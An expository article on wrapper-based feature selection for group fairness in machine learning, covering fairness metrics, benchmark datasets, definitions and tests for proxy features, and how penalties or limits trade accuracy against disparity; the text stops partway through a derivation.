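# Wrapper-based feature selection for group fairness and the accuracy cost of removing proxies

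## Feature selection and group fairness: the basics

In machine learning, feature selection means choosing which input variables a model may use. Practitioners do it to get smaller models, faster training and sometimes better predictions. It can also help reduce discrimination. If a model treats men and women differently, particular inputs may be part of the cause, and a model trained without them may treat the two groups more alike. Removing those inputs may also make the model less accurate, because an input that separates the groups often helps predict the outcome too.

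Suppose a bank must decide on loan applications. It holds records of past borrowers, each containing features (income, existing debt, years in the present job, postcode) and a label, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that link the features to the label and produces a classifier, a rule that predicts from a new applicant's features whether they will repay or default. Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above some threshold. The records also give each borrower's sex, which in this example is the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups to compare when checking for discrimination. Many papers call it the sensitive attribute.

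Group fairness concerns differences between such groups as wholes. Individual fairness concerns whether two similar applicants get the same answer. Brookhouse and Freitas (2023) point out in *Fair Feature Selection* that a classifier can do well on group fairness and badly on individual fairness.

The simplest precaution a bank can take is to delete only the sex column from its data, an approach called unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss it as ineffective because a model can in effect recover the missing attribute from other features that act as proxies. Feature selection for fairness therefore considers whether to remove other features too, such as postcode.

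### Measures of accuracy and disparity

Let Y be the true label, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repays, let Ŷ be the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and let A be the protected attribute, with groups a and b. P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing among the people who satisfy the second. The usual measures are then these:

- Accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the share of predictions that are right.
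- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is P(score of a random repayer > score of a random defaulter). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- The demographic parity difference is |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|, the gap in approval rates.
- The disparate impact ratio is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), where b is the group with the lower approval rate.
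- Equal opportunity holds when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in either group. This chance is the true positive rate.
- Equalized odds holds when, in addition, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b), so that the false positive rates agree as well.

The last two come from Hardt and colleagues. In experiments, researchers mostly report how far a classifier falls short of them, for instance as the larger of the two gaps in rates.

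Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the bank approves 60 from group a and 40 from group b. The demographic parity difference is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. This ratio is below the common threshold of 0.8, which *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, connects with the "80 percent rule" in American debates on disparate impact. Papers differ in their conventions. Brookhouse and Freitas subtract the difference from 1, so this bank would score 0.80, and higher scores are better. Some work on credit codes default, not repayment, as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

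One cannot tell from approval rates alone whether the bank made any mistakes. Suppose it approves exactly the 60 applicants in group a and the 40 in group b who would repay. Its accuracy is then 100% and equalized odds holds, but the approval gap is 0.20 because the base rates (the share of each group with the favourable true label) differ by that much. To close the gap at, say, 50 approvals each, the bank must refuse ten people in group a who would repay and lend to ten in group b who would not. These 20 errors lower accuracy to 90%, and the true positive rates become 0.83 in group a and 1 in group b. No other common approval rate gives fewer errors.

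Real classifiers make mistakes, and then a further conflict appears, this time with calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% repay in each group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. For these they prove that miscalibration within groups plus the imbalance in scores between groups (among people with the same true outcome), suitably weighted, always equals

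mean squared error × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)].

In the loan case the bracket is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, since group a accounts for 60 of the 100 repayers and 40 of the 100 defaulters. The sum can be zero only if the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal. A repair that leaves the squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to the other, and a repair that makes predictions worse increases the total. However, the terms can be positive or negative, so opposite disparities can cancel. Demographic parity is not one of the terms, so a bank can narrow its approval gap and lose some accuracy without contradicting the identity.

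None of the fairness measures is very useful on its own. A bank that refuses every applicant has a demographic parity difference of 0 and also satisfies equalized odds. Any search for a fairer classifier therefore has to measure accuracy too, preferably in a way that does not reward predicting the same answer for everyone.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded selection

There are three general ways to select features, and they differ in what part the classifier plays.

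A filter selects features using statistics of the data, without training the final classifier. The bank might compute how strongly each feature correlates with repayment and keep the top ten. This is quick and does not depend on any particular learning algorithm, but the selected features may not be the best ones for the classifier the bank eventually trains.

A wrapper evaluates a whole subset of features by training a classifier on it and measuring the result. The standard account is Kohavi and John's *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (1997). Most later work traces the idea to this paper, although Kohavi and John credit an earlier one they wrote with Karl Pfleger. They treat the learning algorithm as a black box. For each subset the search proposes, they hide all other columns and use five-fold cross-validation: they split the training data into five parts and train the classifier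 five times, each time testing it on the part left out. The subset's score is the average accuracy minus 0.1 percentage points for each feature in it. When the search ends, the algorithm trains once more on the winning subset, and the reported accuracy comes from a separate test set that the search never used.

Embedded selection happens during the training of a single model. The best-known example is the lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its coefficients that pushes many of them to exactly zero. The selected features are those with non-zero coefficients. A decision tree similarly leaves out any feature it never splits on.

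Kohavi and John argued for preferring wrappers to filters because a feature can be informative about the label without being useful to a given classifier. A small artificial dataset called Corral illustrates this. Its label depends on a combination of four yes-or-no features. A fifth feature is random noise, and a sixth matches the label 75% of the time. A filter will generally keep the sixth because it correlates strongly with the label. But a decision tree that splits on it first divides the few available examples into groups too small to learn the true rule from. A wrapper can detect this harm because it tests features by running the classifier on them.

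In their experiments on eight real datasets, a simple wrapper raised the average accuracy of ID3, a decision-tree algorithm, from 84.5% to 86.7%. It barely changed the average for Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, which was 87.9% both before and after. The wrapper selected features only for accuracy. A wrapper for fairness works the same way but includes a measure of disparity in the score.

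Trying every subset of features takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. There are 16,383 subsets for 14 features and 1,073,741,823 for 30. If one training run takes a second and each subset needs five runs, the bank can try every subset of 14 features in a little under a day, but 30 features would take about 170 years. Each additional feature doubles the work, so faster computers make it feasible to search only a few more features.

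Wrappers therefore evaluate only a small fraction of the possible subsets. The fastest method is greedy search, which starts with no features, adds whichever one improves the score most, and stops when no addition helps. This takes at most 105 evaluations for 14 features and 465 for 30, but it can stop far too early. On Corral, Kohavi and John found that a greedy search took the misleading sixth feature first, after which no single addition helped, and ID3's accuracy fell from 100% with all features to 75% with the selected ones. They got much better results from best-first search, which keeps a list of promising subsets and can return to one it had passed over. A wrapper returns the best subset it evaluated, so a different search may return a different subset.

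### Where a mitigation acts

Feature selection is one of many ways to reduce discrimination, and the literature sorts these methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data. For example, the bank could relabel some borderline past cases. In-processing changes the training procedure, perhaps by adding a penalty for unequal approval rates to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model itself, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found in-processing in 212 of them, pre-processing in 123 and post-processing in 56; 70 publications used more than one type.

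A wrapper fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It changes the set of inputs, so Brookhouse and Freitas describe fair feature selection as a pre-processing step before the final classifier. But it has to train classifiers, usually a great many, to choose those inputs. Its choice is therefore fitted to one learning algorithm, and a bank that later replaces its decision trees with a neural network has no guarantee that the old selection will suit the new model. The bank also needs to know the sex of past borrowers to measure disparity during the search. It does not need to know the sex of new applicants, as it would if it used separate thresholds for each group.

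### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments in this field use the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of articles from 2014 to June 2021, counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that the same three were used most, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still tests on them, along with 120 tasks built from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau.

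The table gives the base rates that *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports for one protected attribute in each dataset. The last column is also the demographic parity difference that an error-free classifier would have.

| Dataset | Favourable label | Groups compared | Base rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | 0.31, 0.11 | 0.20 |
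| COMPAS | No reoffence | White, African-American | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.13 |
| German Credit | Good credit risk | Over 25, 25 and under | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Folktables ACS (employment task) | Employed | White, other | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.06 |

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey and has 48,842 rows and 14 features, few enough to test every subset. Its main weakness is the income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all women in the data therefore have the same label, and a plain logistic regression classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 85% of everyone. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other thresholds, reaching demographic parity lost much more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000. The loss is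 therefore likely to look small in studies that use Adult as it stands.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. Journalists at ProPublica compiled it to check the tool for racial bias. The task is to predict reoffending within two years, but the label is re-arrest, which depends on where and whom the police arrest as well as on who offends. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that true positive rates that are equal on this data may therefore not be equal with respect to actual crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found another problem, a processing error that had kept a disproportionate share of reoffenders in the files.

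German Credit describes people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether they paid every instalment on time. Sex cannot serve as the protected attribute, though many papers use it, because a single variable combines sex and marital status, and one of its codes covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. The original documentation was wrong on this point, and researchers kept extracting a "sex" variable for years after it was corrected. The age results in the table do not have this problem.

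Ding and colleagues built Folktables, a software package that turns ACS records into prediction tasks, to replace the Adult dataset. Its five standard tasks are to predict income above $50,000, public health insurance, a change of address, employment, and a commute longer than 20 minutes. The income task has 1.66 million rows for 2018. All the data are American, and results depend heavily on the state. One post-processing method that equalises approval rates reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others.

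The same instability appears across datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven well-known mitigation methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from 44 datasets. No method was consistently best, and in many cases a method changed accuracy or disparity by no more than 0.01. Feature selection was not among the seven, but its published results come mostly from the same few datasets, and a ranking obtained on Adult and German Credit may not hold on a third.

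## What makes a feature a proxy for a protected attribute

A bank that wants to remove proxies for race from its loan model must first decide which features are proxies. Researchers disagree on the definition, and depending on which one the bank uses, the list can include almost every column in its records or none of them. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of claim. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that addresses in the data carry information about race. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about one model, and it can be false even when the first claim is true.

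### Definitions

The loosest definition counts any feature that is statistically associated with the protected attribute. In a large dataset this includes nearly every feature, since even a slight difference between men and women or between ethnic groups is enough. Nobody would think of removing some of these features. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race. But it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the allele causes the disease.

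Proxy capacity is a more specific idea than proxy in general, and means how well one can recover the group from the feature. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts the term from Tschantz. Capacity runs only from feature to group. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, for example, a member's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex reveals little about which locker they have. Capacity is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is too much. It doesn't depend on the outcome being predicted, so the sickle-cell test has the same capacity for race whether a model predicts anaemia or loan defaults.

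The US Federal Reserve used a narrower definition when Congress asked it to study the effects of credit scoring on minorities. On this view, a feature is purely a proxy if it predicts repayment only because it correlates with group membership, which in turn correlates with repayment. Once the group is known, such a feature adds nothing:

P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | A).

To check for this, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes re-estimating a scoring model on people from a single group, where group membership cannot help the prediction. A feature that works solely as a proxy should have little weight in the new model, and a partial proxy should have a noticeably different weight than in the original. The definition works well for the sickle-cell test, because the allele predicts the disease within every racial group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See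 Me Now You Don't*, objects that the definition depends on the prediction task, so the same feature can be a proxy in one model and not in another, however strongly it correlates with the group.

Causal accounts start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute (something the attribute influences, directly or through other variables) that "we choose to label as a proxy". A descendant whose influence people accept as legitimate is instead a resolving variable. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if

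P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

where do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p for everyone and letting its own effects follow.

Data cannot settle which label a feature deserves, so this account leaves the decision to whoever assigns the labels. The causal diagram may also be wrong, and the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the verdict depends on having a valid one. Some plausible proxies are not descendants of the attribute they stand in for. Tschantz mentions an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and therefore prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, but the low costs do not cause the willingness.

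### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on "husband". The Adult dataset records each person's relationship to the householder, and Weerts and colleagues count 19,715 men and one woman among its husbands, and 2,328 women and three men among its wives. The two values therefore predict sex almost perfectly. They also depend causally on sex, since a husband would have been recorded as a wife if he were female. But "husband" is not purely a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition, because marriage also predicts income among men. Ceccon and colleagues report that 45% of married people in Adult earn above $50,000, compared with 7% of everyone else and 31% of men as a whole. A definition that exempts the sickle-cell test therefore also exempts "husband", even though the word means "married man". Merging the two values into "spouse" would weaken the association with sex but not remove it,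 because 89% of the spouses in the data are men.

The length of a person's credit history is related to age because young people cannot have a long one. The Federal Reserve built its own scoring model from a sample of about 300,000 credit records and found that this feature was partly a proxy for age. When it dropped the average age of a person's accounts from the part of the model for people with clean files, the scores of people under 30 rose by 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gap between them and people aged 62 or over shrank by about a quarter. When it kept the feature but estimated its weight among people of similar age, the scores of the young fell and those of the old rose. A bank would therefore delete the feature if it wanted a smaller gap between age groups, but keep it and change its weight if it only wanted to stop the feature from acting as a proxy for age.

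Postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race, but how good a proxy it is depends on where the bank lends. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. There is no obvious rule for choosing among these populations. Postcode may also predict default for reasons unconnected with race, such as a local factory closure, and only a comparison within racial groups can show how much of its predictive value comes from such reasons. American lenders often do not know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma warns that testing postcode against an estimate that was itself computed from addresses does not work.

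In the Federal Reserve's credit-scoring model, the average score for black people was 28.3 points below that for non-Hispanic white people, so by the loosest definition the score is a proxy for race. But re-estimating the model within a single racial group hardly changed anyone's score, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the model's inputs were not proxies for race to any substantive degree. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, consider the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy limited, and they say its conclusion helped credit scores keep their place in American lending. The result shows that the inputs predict repayment within racial groups, but not that the score is free of information about race. A bank that wants to narrow its approval gap still has to deal with the difference in average scores.

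### Proxies made of several features

None of the inputs to that model had a correlation with race above 0.1. A large difference in scores can therefore arise from features that are each only weakly correlated with race. Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are several features that together reveal the group. Their example is a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Once enough girls have graduated, having attended the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, and so is being above a certain age, but everyone who attended the school and is old enough must be a man. Tschantz similarly notes that the language a person speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant if one also knows the country they live in.

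In the extreme case, neither feature alone helps predict the group. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent, each is "yes" for half of all applicants, and an applicant belongs to group b exactly when the two answers differ. Given only one of the answers, the probability that the applicant is in group b is still one half, so neither feature is correlated with the group, even though the two together determine it.

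Deleting either of the two features destroys the proxy, so the bank can keep whichever is more useful for predicting repayment. Deleting one feature removes less when proxies are redundant. In Adult, for example, deleting the relationship field leaves much of the same information in the separate marital status field. A search that scores whole subsets of features can distinguish these cases, but checking one column at a time cannot.

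### From capacity to use

A feature that could reveal the group can do harm only if it also influences the model's predictions, a condition Weerts and colleagues call proxy use. A photograph of a face, for example, usually reveals skin colour, but a face recognition system does not necessarily treat people differently because of it. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient gives a first indication of use. In a more complicated model, an auditor can change the feature's value for a particular applicant and see whether the decision changes.

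Whether a model counts as discriminating through a feature can depend on what the auditor holds fixed. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that screens applicants for software jobs, giving a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the subject barely moves the score. But students of software engineering start programming earlier than others, so subject influences experience. Under the causal definition, changing the subject also changes the experience that follows from it. The model may then count as discriminating through degree subject even though it hardly uses that feature, and deleting the subject column would do almost nothing to prevent this.

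Tschantz draws a similar distinction for deletion. One experiment removes a feature from the inputs of a finished model, perhaps by replacing everyone's value with the average, and measures whether the model's predictions become less correlated with the group. This shows how the existing model uses the feature. Another experiment removes the feature and retrains the model, which may then rely on a substitute. A wrapper always runs the second kind of experiment. It measures the disparity that results when a feature is unavailable, and no one has to decide beforehand whether the feature is a proxy.

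In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for proxies in single decisions. They define an explanation of a decision as a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the same result for anyone who shares them. They add background knowledge, meaning rules that all real applicants satisfy. Given these rules, a feature is a proxy if there is some context, mentioning neither it nor the protected attribute, in which one can deduce the group with the feature's value but not without it. In the German Credit data, for example, they find no single woman who wants a loan for a car. Given the context "the loan is for a car", "single" therefore implies "male". The classifier rates one applicant, Yahya, a good risk, and the explanation includes his marital status and the purpose of the loan but not his sex. Since only men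 can fit that explanation, they count the decision as proxy discrimination in his favour.

The example is weak evidence about real borrowers, because German Credit does not record sex reliably. The definition also requires a deduction without exceptions, so the one woman among the 19,716 people recorded as husbands in Adult would stop "husband" from implying "male". But the definition can explain why a particular applicant got a particular answer, which measures computed over a whole dataset cannot.

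### Measuring capacity

The simplest measure is the correlation between the feature and a 0-or-1 indicator of the group, but it detects only linear relationships. If a group is concentrated in the middle of the feature's range, the correlation can be near zero.

Mutual information does not have this limitation. It measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) log [P(x, a) / (P(x) P(a))],

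where the sum runs over all combinations of feature value x and group a. It is zero if the two are independent. Weerts and colleagues compute it for Adult and find that relationship has the highest value for sex, at 0.271, followed by marital status at 0.112 and occupation at 0.099. They give the maximum as 1, but the figure matches a calculation in natural logarithms, for which the maximum is the total uncertainty about sex in Adult, about 0.64. The field therefore removes some 43% of that uncertainty. This is still a modest number for a field in which two values settle the question almost completely. The other values (such as "own child" and "not in family") are much less informative, and mutual information averages over all of them. Weerts and colleagues recommend looking at the table of counts as well.

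Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous features because it requires the full probability distribution. *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2023) avoids this problem by using a kernel measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. This measure compares every pair of records to test whether pairs that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. The paper applies it to features and the label, so the scores show which features matter for the outcome. The same calculation with the group in place of the label would show which features reveal the group.

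These measures usually take one feature at a time. To measure several jointly, one can train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from them. Ceccon and colleagues do this with all the non-protected features and use the classifier's AUC as the strength of the proxies in a dataset. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, though another type of model might do better. Tschantz gives the example of group membership that depends on the product of two features, which a linear model cannot represent but a more flexible one can. Weerts and colleagues therefore advise using the same type of model for the check as for the decisions. A bank that tests with logistic regression and then makes lending decisions with a neural network may miss proxies that the network can use.

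Testing many features, combinations and subgroups against several protected attributes also produces false positives, because some will appear to reveal a group by chance alone. All 23 people in Adult who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is too few people to establish much.

### Sharma's test

Sharma's November 2026 paper proposes a test for features that reveal group membership only in part of their range. Sharma works for Upstart, an American AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in lenders accepting them.

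The test divides a feature into regions. For a categorical feature, each value is a region; for a numerical one, the regions might be ten bins with equal numbers of people. The test computes the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and the highest of these shares is the test statistic. The feature counts as a proxy if the statistic reaches a threshold T.

A single threshold for all groups would treat them unequally. Suppose T were always 0.95. For a group that makes up half the population, the region would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3%, it would have to multiply them by about 614, so hardly any feature would ever count as a proxy for a small minority. Sharma instead fixes the multiplier B, known as the Bayes factor, and derives the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

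T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π).

With B = 19 and π = 0.2, this gives 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8) = 0.826. The same result follows from the odds. A group with a 20% share has odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 19 gives odds of 4.75, or a share of 4.75 / 5.75 = 0.826.

To compare this statistic with older measures, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. In the "local pocket" version, the group was concentrated in one tenth of the feature's range, near the middle. At strength 19, its true share there was exactly 0.826, while elsewhere it was about 0.13. The measures came out as follows:

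| Measure | Local pocket, strength 19 | Smooth rise, strength 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group share | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Mutual information | 0.098 | 0.204 |
| Cramér's V | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the smooth version, the group's share rises steadily with the feature, and every measure detects the association. In the pocket version, correlation and AUC detect almost nothing. This comparison somewhat favours the new test, because Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, also detects the pocket, with a value of 0.50. The AUC is low because Sharma ranks people by the raw value of the feature, whereas a classifier that had learned where the pocket lies would reach about 0.70. The new test's statistic of 0.78 is also below the threshold of 0.826, so the test would not flag the feature at this strength. This may be partly because the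 pocket straddles two bins and is diluted in both.

On Adult, with B = 19, the test flags "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flags work in private household service, where 94% of the 242 workers are women, although the mutual information between this occupation and sex is only 0.004. Country of birth shows the test's advantage over mutual information most clearly. Birth in the United States has higher mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race (0.035) than birth in the Philippines does (0.019), because far more people were born in the United States. But only 1% of people born in the United States are Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 95% of those born in the Philippines, and the test flags only birth in the Philippines.

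Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. In Californian census data, Sharma sets B = 3 and finds that education is a proxy for the census category "some other race", because at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma belong to it and the threshold is 28%. With B = 19, the threshold would be about 72% and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests that lenders could set B by looking at features already agreed to be acceptable, such as credit scores. This would make the test consistent with existing practice, but lenders could not then use it to question that practice.

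A feature can also badly affect a group that isn't concentrated in any of the feature's values. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants, and a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for half of all applicants, including every member of the group. The group's share among the "yes" answers is only 6%, far below the threshold of 37% for B = 19. But a model that refused everyone who answered "yes" would refuse the whole group while approving more than half of everyone else.

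The test misses complex proxies because it examines one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each stay below the threshold and still reveal the group together, and that such combinations are probably essential for predicting creditworthiness where it differs between groups. For these proxies, Sharma relies on measuring the disparity in the model's decisions.

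## Scoring feature subsets for accuracy and fairness with a trained classifier

A wrapper measures the gap between groups in a model's decisions for every subset of features it tries. To use one, the bank must decide how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap, because the formula that ranks the subsets depends on that decision.

### The search loop

Before the search begins, the bank sets aside part of its data as a test set and divides the rest into folds, say five. It also fixes the learning algorithm, the measure of disparity and the approval threshold. The search then runs as follows:

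1. The search proposes a subset of features, such as income and repayment history.
2. The algorithm trains a classifier on four of the folds, using only those features.
3. The classifier predicts the outcome for everyone in the fifth fold. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until each fold has had its turn.
4. The program compares the predictions with the true labels to get the accuracy, and compares the groups to get the disparity.
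5. A formula combines the two numbers into a score.
6. The search proposes another subset in light of the scores so far, and the loop continues until no proposal improves the score or time runs out.
7. The algorithm trains once more on all the folds with the winning subset, and the bank measures accuracy and disparity on the test set.

The bank should do step 7 only once. If it picks another subset because the test result was disappointing, the test set becomes part of the search.

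Steps 4 and 7 require the protected attribute, even if no classifier ever receives it as an input. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes this as a common regulatory arrangement, in which the lender leaves race out of the lending model and keeps it only to check for disparities. With cross-validation, everyone outside the test set is in the validation fold at some point, so the bank needs the attribute for all of them. If it has only estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, the search will narrow the gap between the estimated groups, which may differ from the real groups.

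Disparity is harder to measure precisely than accuracy because the precision depends on the size of each group. If a fold contains 50 people from each group and the true approval rate is 50% in both, the measured gap still has a standard error of 0.10. Pooling the predictions from all the folds and computing one gap is better than averaging the absolute gaps from each fold, because gaps of +0.08 and −0.08 would then average to 0.08 instead of zero. Atif and Giudici point out that changing the approval threshold can also make a model look more or less fair, even though its scores stay the same.

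### Penalties and limits

The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to subtract a penalty:

score = accuracy − w × disparity.

The weight w is the number of points of accuracy the bank would give up to reduce the disparity by one point. With w = 0, the method is an ordinary wrapper that selects for accuracy alone. Alternatively, the bank can set a limit on disparity and choose the most accurate subset that does not exceed it.

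Suppose the bank has only three features, repayment history (H), income (I) and postcode (P), and gets these invented results:

| Features | Accuracy | Disparity | Score with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| I | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| P | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| H, I | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| H, P | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| I, P | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| H, I, P | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

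With w = 0, the full set HIP has the best score, 0.81. With w = 0.5, the best subset is HI, so the bank drops postcode and loses three points of accuracy. The switch comes where the two scores are equal:

0.81 − 0.22w = 0.78 − 0.10w, so w = 0.25.

Above w = 1, the best non-empty subset is H alone. A very large w favors a useless model that has no features and gives everyone the same answer. If that answer is right 60% of the time, the model scores 0.60 at any w and beats H once w exceeds about 2.3.

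With a constraint on disparity, the bank selects HI for any limit from 0.10 up to just below 0.22. A limit is easier to discuss than a weight because people can understand "approval rates may differ by at most 15 points" without seeing the formula. But a limit of 0.15 excludes a subset with a disparity of 0.151 however accurate it is, and lowering a subset's disparity from 0.149 to 0.02 does not improve its ranking.

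A constraint can also select subsets that no penalty weight would. If HI had an accuracy of only 0.75, it would score higher than H only for weights below 0.25 and higher than HIP only for weights above 0.5, so it would never score highest. It would still be the best choice under a limit of 0.15.

The effect of a given weight w depends on the disparity measure. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the demographic parity difference is 0.20, but the disparate impact ratio falls short of 1 by 0.33, so the same w penalises the same decisions more heavily if the bank uses the ratio. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), which is about medical prediction rather than feature selection, rescales both accuracy and unfairness before weighting them, so that an unfairness of 1 means "as unfair as the model with no penalty" and 0 means no unfairness. Other methods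 avoid choosing a weight by keeping accuracy and disparity separate and using Pareto or lexicographic ranking.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

The bank can test all seven subsets of three features, but with more features it needs a search strategy. The two classic strategies change one feature at a time. Forward selection is the greedy search that starts with no features. With w = 0, it picks H, the most accurate single feature, then adds P, then I, and ends at HIP. With w = 0.5, it picks H (0.71), adds I (0.73), and stops because adding P would reduce the score to 0.70.

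Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at a time. With w = 0.5, it starts at HIP (0.70) and tries dropping each feature. Dropping postcode gives 0.73, dropping income 0.68 and dropping history 0.62, so it drops postcode. No further removal raises the score, so it also ends at HI.

At the second step with w = 0, the disparity rose from 0.06 to 0.24, and the score did not penalize the increase. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) found a similar effect on real data. It examined common steps in preparing data for training, and ordinary feature selection often increased unfairness on German Credit, Adult and a bank-marketing dataset. Its explanation is that when few features remain, those that encode unfairness can dominate the predictions. A selection method that discarded fewer features had little or no such effect.

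Both strategies evaluate at most n(n + 1)/2 subsets, so with 14 features and five-fold cross-validation, each trains up to 525 classifiers. Backward elimination is slower in practice because its first models use nearly all the features.

The amount of computation also depends on what counts as a feature. Many algorithms need numbers as inputs, so programmers often replace a categorical column with one yes-or-no column for each of its values, which is called one-hot encoding. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021), in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, get 108 features from the Adult dataset this way, and forward selection could then require scoring 5,886 subsets.

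Plain forward selection never removes a feature it has added. If it adds postcode early and later adds features that make postcode unnecessary, postcode stays. Floating search fixes this by checking after each addition whether removing an earlier feature would improve the score.

### Experiments with a penalty

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, tested the unfairness penalty. They focused on procedural fairness, the fairness of the process that leads to a decision, including the information it uses. Their method subtracts w × unfairness when it measures the benefit of adding a feature. They measured accuracy as AUC and tried five values of the weight w from 0 to 4, with six measures of unfairness, three classifiers and four datasets, one of them simulated.

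In most combinations, unfairness fell as the weight rose, and the method selected sensitive and unfair features less often. Accuracy also fell, by an amount Belitz and colleagues call generally proportional and acceptable. In a few combinations, unfairness was low from the start, and raising the weight changed neither unfairness nor accuracy. They conclude that the method reduces accuracy only when it also reduces unfairness.

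This is partly a consequence of the formula. Suppose one subset, with accuracy a and disparity d, has the best score at weight w, and another, with accuracy a′ and disparity d′, has the best score at a larger weight w′. Then

a − w·d ≥ a′ − w·d′ and a′ − w′·d′ ≥ a − w′·d.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(d − d′) ≥ 0, so the disparity cannot rise. Rearranging each one gives

w(d − d′) ≤ a − a′ ≤ w′(d − d′).

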